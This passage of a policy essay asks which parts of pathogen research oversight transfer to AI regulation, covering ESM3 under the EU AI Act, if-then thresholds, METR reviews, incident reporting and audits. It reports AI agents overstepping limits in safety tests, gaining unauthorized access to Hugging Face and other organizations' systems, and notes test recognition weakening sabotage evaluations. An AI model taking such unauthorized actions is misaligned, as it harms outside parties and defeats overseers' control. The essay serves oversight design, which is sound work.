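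If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, the last useful time to review the model is just before publication. Mistakes in a review are easier to correct when the model stays on the company's servers, so regulators could reasonably accept a faster or less certain review in that case. Neither review prevents theft, which can suddenly put a closed model's weights in outsiders' hands. The risk of theft is a good reason to check a developer's security before it trains a very dangerous model, much as the Select Agent Program inspects a laboratory before the pathogens arrive.

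### AI models for biology

The two systems of oversight fit together badly when AI models design biological molecules. Under its 2026 pathogen policy, the U.S. government restricts making a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but not designing it. The policy allows purely computational research even if it produces "novel forms of biological agents", unless the research involves an entity of concern, such as an institution in a country that the government considers a security risk.

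There is a sensible case for this exemption, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone and scientists use the same software to develop vaccines and treatments. But the next person to use the design may not be seeking a federal grant, so their work may not be reviewed. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of knowledge, and a workable design for a dangerous pathogen would be a fairly clear example.

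The White House's new life sciences policy sets up a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are coming together, rather than imposing a ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a month earlier the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter asking lawmakers to go further and require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Such a law would add a check between the design and the laboratory, regardless of who paid for the research.

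In Europe, the argument is about whether these models count as general-purpose AI. Much of it concerns ESM3, a family of protein prediction and design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters (weights). The two larger versions, which have up to 98 billion, are available only through the company's servers.

The EU's AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all of them involve proteins. The European Commission's guidelines add a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

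*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should cover ESM3 but concludes that it doesn't appear to at present. According to the guidelines, language matters because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests that "language" means human language. The guidelines also list models of weather and physical systems among those outside the rules.

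Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, agrees that the guidelines seem to exclude such models but offers two readings that would include them. One treats protein sequences as a language, since the text doesn't say the language must be human. The other relies on a separate paragraph, under which a model that fails the rough test can still qualify, "exceptionally", if it is general enough.

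The second route is more convincing because it depends on generality, which is the Act's own criterion. Calling proteins a language is a useful metaphor for scientists, but it stretches the guidelines' explanation of why language matters. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The language route may also miss the version that is hardest to control. Qureshi and colleagues give $1.07 \times 10^{24}$ operations as the training computation of the smallest ESM3 model, whereas Hopkins gives about the same figure for the largest, which is more plausible. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of data. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives:

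$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (7.71 \times 10^{11}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21}$$

That is about a fifteenth of the Commission's threshold. If the estimate is right, counting proteins as a language would extend coverage to the large model, which its developer can still withdraw, but not to the small one, which anyone can download.

The EU's strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. ESM3 is well below the $10^{25}$ operations at which the law presumes such risk, but the Commission can designate smaller models, and the criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. However, it can't designate a model that isn't general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and revise its guidelines, or that legislators amend the Act to remove the requirement that a model be general-purpose, which would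 take longer.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are, and the evidence on that is limited. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps toward a biological attack, but they worked from its documentation and call their ratings subjective. Peppin and colleagues had earlier doubted that such tools added much real-world risk.

Hopkins distinguishes language models, which may help more people carry out an attack, from some biological models, which could also make the attack deadlier. This is a particular reason for a severity-based rule to cover biological models. Yet if the figure of about $10^{24}$ operations is right for the largest ESM3 model, it used only a hundredth of the computation needed to fall under California's or New York's law.

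## Which parts of the pathogen approach still work for AI?

Most of the procedures in the pathogen rules still work for AI because they deal with biased judges, hidden mistakes and surprising results, which are also problems in AI development. But the rules' definition of danger works only in narrow areas such as biology, because it depends on knowing which traits make a pathogen dangerous, and nobody has a similar list for AI in general.

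### Defining danger by its outcome

In 2016, the NSABB stopped naming viruses and instead described the result it feared, so that covering another virus like H7N9 would not require an amendment. This worked in principle because biologists knew roughly what a pathogen needs to cause a pandemic. AI developers have comparable knowledge only where the harm would come through a pathogen or another danger that experts already understand.

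Within biology, the same idea can guide the choice of tests. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US National Academies committee considered three ways someone could misuse AI tools made for biology. The tools of the time could design toxins, but the harm would probably stay local. They might be able to model a few features related to how harmful an existing pathogen is, though scarce data limited them. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, but the committee thought this ability would increase pandemic risk more than any other.

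AI was therefore best at the least harmful of the three tasks. An evaluator who tested whatever AI did well would have spent most of the time on toxins. Because testing time is scarce and a pandemic is far worse than a poisoning, it is better to choose tests by the harm that could result, which would have meant continuing to check for virus design even while every model failed. The ranking by harm doesn't depend on the committee's findings about what AI could do, which are now more than a year and a half old.

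Ranking harms by severity is rougher outside biology. Experts can probably agree that a long power grid failure is worse than a bank outage, but they have no traits that would let them predict either. OpenAI's framework and the EU's code of practice already select a few areas by how bad the outcome could be, and this part of the pathogen approach may not extend any further.

### Acting before proof

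The "reasonably anticipated" standard relies on experts who can judge from a proposal what an experiment is likely to produce. Predictions based on an AI developer's training plan are much less reliable, but the developer can measure the model during training.

The National Academies' committee recommended an "if-then" strategy that combines forecasts with measurements. Officials agree in advance on which signs to look for and how to respond to each. If someone collects a certain dataset, evaluators monitor for a certain ability, and if that ability appears, they watch for a certain output. For instance, if scientists established clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and disease severity, evaluators would check whether AI models could predict or design that severity. Crossing a threshold triggers a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk, but does not automatically ban anything.

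The committee started with data because AI models for biology need large, reliable datasets, and few exist. A new dataset can therefore be an early sign that models may gain a new ability.

*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, praises the strategy for relying on observable signs instead of predicting which abilities will emerge. This praise is a little too generous, because somebody still has to predict which dataset would lead to which ability. But a wrong prediction under this strategy leads only to some unnecessary monitoring, while one under the 2026 pathogen policy can stop a project.

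Data is a poorer warning sign for general-purpose models. These models learn from enormous collections of text and then from reinforcement learning, so a new skill may not come from any dataset an outsider could have monitored. Evaluators would need other early signs, such as partial success on a long task or a faster pace of research. Anthropic took a step in this direction in November, when it decided, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI research. An if-then rule would improve on this by stating beforehand which safeguards the forecast should trigger.

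### Safety research needs review too

A virus that could cause a pandemic is equally dangerous whether someone made it for a vaccine or a weapon, but the 2017 guidance exempted vaccine and surveillance work. The 2024 policy ended the exemption, stating that such work would typically fall outside its scope but that scientists should watch for unexpected results. Epstein approves of the change, arguing that these goals are worthy but "not infinitely so" and that a proposal should demonstrate that its benefits justify its risks.

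This part of the pathogen approach applies to AI almost unchanged, because several of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened during safety tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network and had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations.

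Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

A rule that exempted safety research would not have covered any of these incidents. The testers had a good reason to run the models without their usual safeguards, since they wanted to measure what the models could do, but doing so made the tests riskier than ordinary use.

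Purpose should still count when reviewers weigh benefits against risks. A footnote in the U.S. government's 2026 policy counts a contribution to medical countermeasures in that weighing. Agency heads can also request a faster review for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. AI safety tests could have a faster review too. A regulator might approve a sealed test environment once and let evaluators use it for many models, as long as someone regularly checked that it was still sealed.

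Companies already have to restrict some users whose purposes may be good. Anthropic cut off several biologists in 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the company called them "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. The National Academies' committee warns that confusing capability with intent could needlessly restrict research. The two positions are compatible if companies use capability to choose which users to review more closely, then consider intent when deciding how to respond.

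### Reviewers without a stake

The pathogen rules moved review above the funding agency because an agency that likes a proposal may review it too leniently. AI companies have a much stronger reason to be lenient, since they hope to sell the model they are judging. Independent review should therefore be at least as valuable for AI, but it works only if reviewers can see the evidence and their objections have some effect.

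Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) show how much a fairly limited review can find. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, examines Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

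If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, this agreement becomes less reassuring as models grow more capable.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the internal version, so they could not check it against the company's other records. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions.

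Anthropic has since changed its terms for outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also lists conditions for independence, such as holding no equity in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The article also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

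Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

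The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, but the criticism of its independence is weaker because METR has repeatedly published unwelcome findings. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its claim about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found weak reasoning in parts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and warned that the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results. Social ties might still soften a reviewer's judgment in ways no reader could see, so it would be better for a regulator to choose and pay the reviewers.

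The pathogen system is also a weaker model here than it used to be. Under P3CO, an agency could not fund a project the department had rejected. The U.S. government's 2026 policy bars members of the new review body from having conflicts of interest and requires their names to be disclosed, but the funding agencies set up the body, and it gives them only a "final recommendation". The policy doesn't specify what happens if an agency disagrees.

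### Publishing what reviewers found

Reviewers can correct a public misunderstanding only if they can publish. The new pathogen body must report every year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, laboratory safety or confidential business information. Even this modest requirement would have revealed much earlier that P3CO was reviewing almost nothing.

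AI companies have similar reasons for secrecy, plus one that is harder to assess. Anthropic said that the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment of its research could speed up other developers. This may well be true, but a company would want to hide such evidence from competitors even if it had no concern about safety, so an outsider can't tell whether safety or competition mattered more.

METR's partial solution is worth copying. Its agreement let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still couldn't check the hidden evidence, but they knew roughly how much of the argument rested on it.

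In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that transparency about evidence of risk matters more for AI than for an established industry. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that standards can't develop while everyone relies on private judgment.

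Biologists had a milder form of this difficulty because experts could interpret "highly virulent" differently, but they could at least argue about published experiments. If people reviewing AI publish only a verdict, other researchers can't find its mistakes or learn how to improve the next review.

### Stopping when results are worse than expected

Under the 2026 policy, a scientist must stop work and report within 24 hours if a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. If the concern is only that the project might belong to the category that needs review, the scientist should also stop work and inform the agency, but the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply.

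The duty makes sense because no forecast is perfect, and it relies on a scientist noticing the change. AI oversight needs it too. AI developers can have an advantage in noticing changes, because computers can record everything an agent does, while a virus leaves no such record.

But a reporting deadline, whether 24 hours or California's 15 days, makes little difference if nobody reads the records that show an incident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company found transcripts that the search had missed. They showed a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for seven months.

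A stop rule for AI should therefore come with a duty to monitor and a list of events that require a report, such as an agent gaining access to an outside system. Engineers who find something strange in a log shouldn't have to decide whether it could have "significant negative societal consequences", as the pathogen policy's wording would require.

The 2026 incidents happened in testing, where a company can suspend a single evaluation or training run without its customers noticing. That makes it easier to decide what to stop than if the company had to withdraw a popular model, which would be very costly. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to problems in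 the models, including a readiness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A pause gives engineers time to fix the security, but the problems in the models may take much longer to fix.

These were voluntary decisions, made when the incidents were already public or about to become public. A legal duty would matter most when a company found an incident nobody else knew about.

### Auditing the projects that nobody flagged

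Under the 2026 policy, random audits can cover up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not potentially dangerous. If an institution files $k$ false declarations and the auditors pick a quarter of all declarations, the chance that they pick at least one false one is roughly:

$$1 - 0.75^k$$

The chance of catching at least one is 25% for a single false declaration, 76% for five and 94% for ten. A random audit is therefore likely to catch repeated false declarations but will probably miss a single one. It can also be used to estimate how many declarations are false. If auditors checked 250 of 1,000 declarations and found five false ones, they could estimate that there were about 20 in all.

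AI developers already make something like these declarations when they publish an assessment that a new model is below a threshold. METR in effect audited one when it considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold for AI research. But so few companies build the most capable models that auditing a quarter of them would cover only one or two. Auditors should instead sample the companies' decisions, including decisions *not* to retest a model after giving it new tools or more computation.

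A targeted search works better than a random sample for rare incidents. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is mildly reassuring, because a method that caught only half of such incidents would have had a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four. But this assumes that any undiscovered incidents resemble the known ones. The company was also using one version of Claude to look for misconduct by other versions. An outside auditor could test the method by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the method finds.

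Because of the problem with standards that Cotra raises, auditors can't show that a company's statement "we judge the risk to be low" is false. But they can check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether its monitoring covered every training run, and whether it investigated the alarms. Those checks would have been useful in 2026. The fourth incident was discovered because Anthropic was preparing records for an outsider.

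### Revising the rules

The White House must review the 2026 pathogen policy at least every four years. That isn't especially fast even for biology, but the traits that make a virus dangerous change little in that time. Four years is far too long for AI. AI models' efficiency on TasteVal, the benchmark of research skill, doubled every 14 months on the older, slower trend, or increased about elevenfold over four years.

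Revising official rules can take almost as long as the interval between reviews. According to Epstein, the health department asked the NSABB to review the rules on enhanced pathogens in February 2022. The board reported in March 2023, and the White House issued a new policy in May 2024 that was due to take effect a year later. On the same schedule, an AI rule written for the models of early 2022 would have taken effect more than two years after ChatGPT was released.

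Companies can move much faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report in the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons, the dates that reports cover, the redaction rules, and the review arrangements. This speed is useful when a test stops being informative, but it also lets a company loosen a rule it is about to break.

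A sensible compromise would be to state the rule's purpose in law and let a regulator revise the tests and thresholds at least once a year. California already requires a yearly review of its definitions. The next review should come sooner if there is a serious incident or if the best models score almost perfectly on a test. Companies could tighten their own thresholds at any time but would need an outsider's agreement to relax them.

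| Feature of the pathogen rules | What it relies on | Does it work for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger defined by outcome | Known traits that lead to harm | In biology, and roughly in a few other areas |
| Action on informed expectation | Experts who can forecast results | Yes, with measurements and agreed if-then steps |
| No exemption by purpose | Danger that doesn't depend on intent | Yes, almost unchanged |
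| Review by people without a stake | Access, independence and authority | Yes, but current reviewers lack authority |
| Stopping and reporting within 24 hours | Somebody noticing the problem | Yes, with monitoring and a list of reportable events |
| Random audits of up to 25% of negative declarations | Many declarations that auditors can check | Yes, for decisions and records; rare incidents need a targeted search |
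| Publishing what was reviewed | Secrets that reviewers can separate from findings | Partly, if reviewers can say what is missing |
| Revision every four years | Slow change in what makes the subject dangerous | Only with yearly and event-driven reviews |

### Too vague or too narrow

Good procedures can't make up for poor criteria for deciding what to review, and the pathogen rules have been both too narrow and too broad. P3CO let nearly all research proceed without review, while the 2025 order stopped tuberculosis research. An AI rule that covered any model that "could" cause serious harm would cover every model, and small developers without lawyers might abandon harmless work because they couldn't tell what regulators wanted.

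A narrow rule can be just as unsatisfactory. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the separate framework Anthropic uses for its legal duties contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when tests go out of date within months, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, so rules that begin at release would start too late. Anthropic's August risk report describes a review before internal deployment, but a company can drop a voluntary practice more easily than a binding one.

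The best answer to both objections is a broad, quick first stage followed by a demanding review of far fewer changes. Suppose developers plan 1,000 changes to their models in a year, and 10 of these are dangerous. A broad trigger catches 9 of the 10, along with 291 harmless changes. If all 300 must wait 90 days for a full review, the harmless changes are delayed by a total of about 26,000 days. If all 300 get a one-day check first, and only the 9 dangerous changes and 21 harmless ones go on to the full review, the total delay to harmless changes falls to about 2,200 days.

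The 2026 pathogen policy also has two levels, but work that might belong to the lower one has to stop while it waits for review. The executive order of May 2025 worked similarly, and the 40 projects suspended under it are still waiting. The National Academies' thresholds are a better guide for the first stage, because crossing one starts an assessment but doesn't stop the work. The quick check must also catch dangerous changes, and auditors could test whether it does by fully reviewing a random sample of the changes it cleared.
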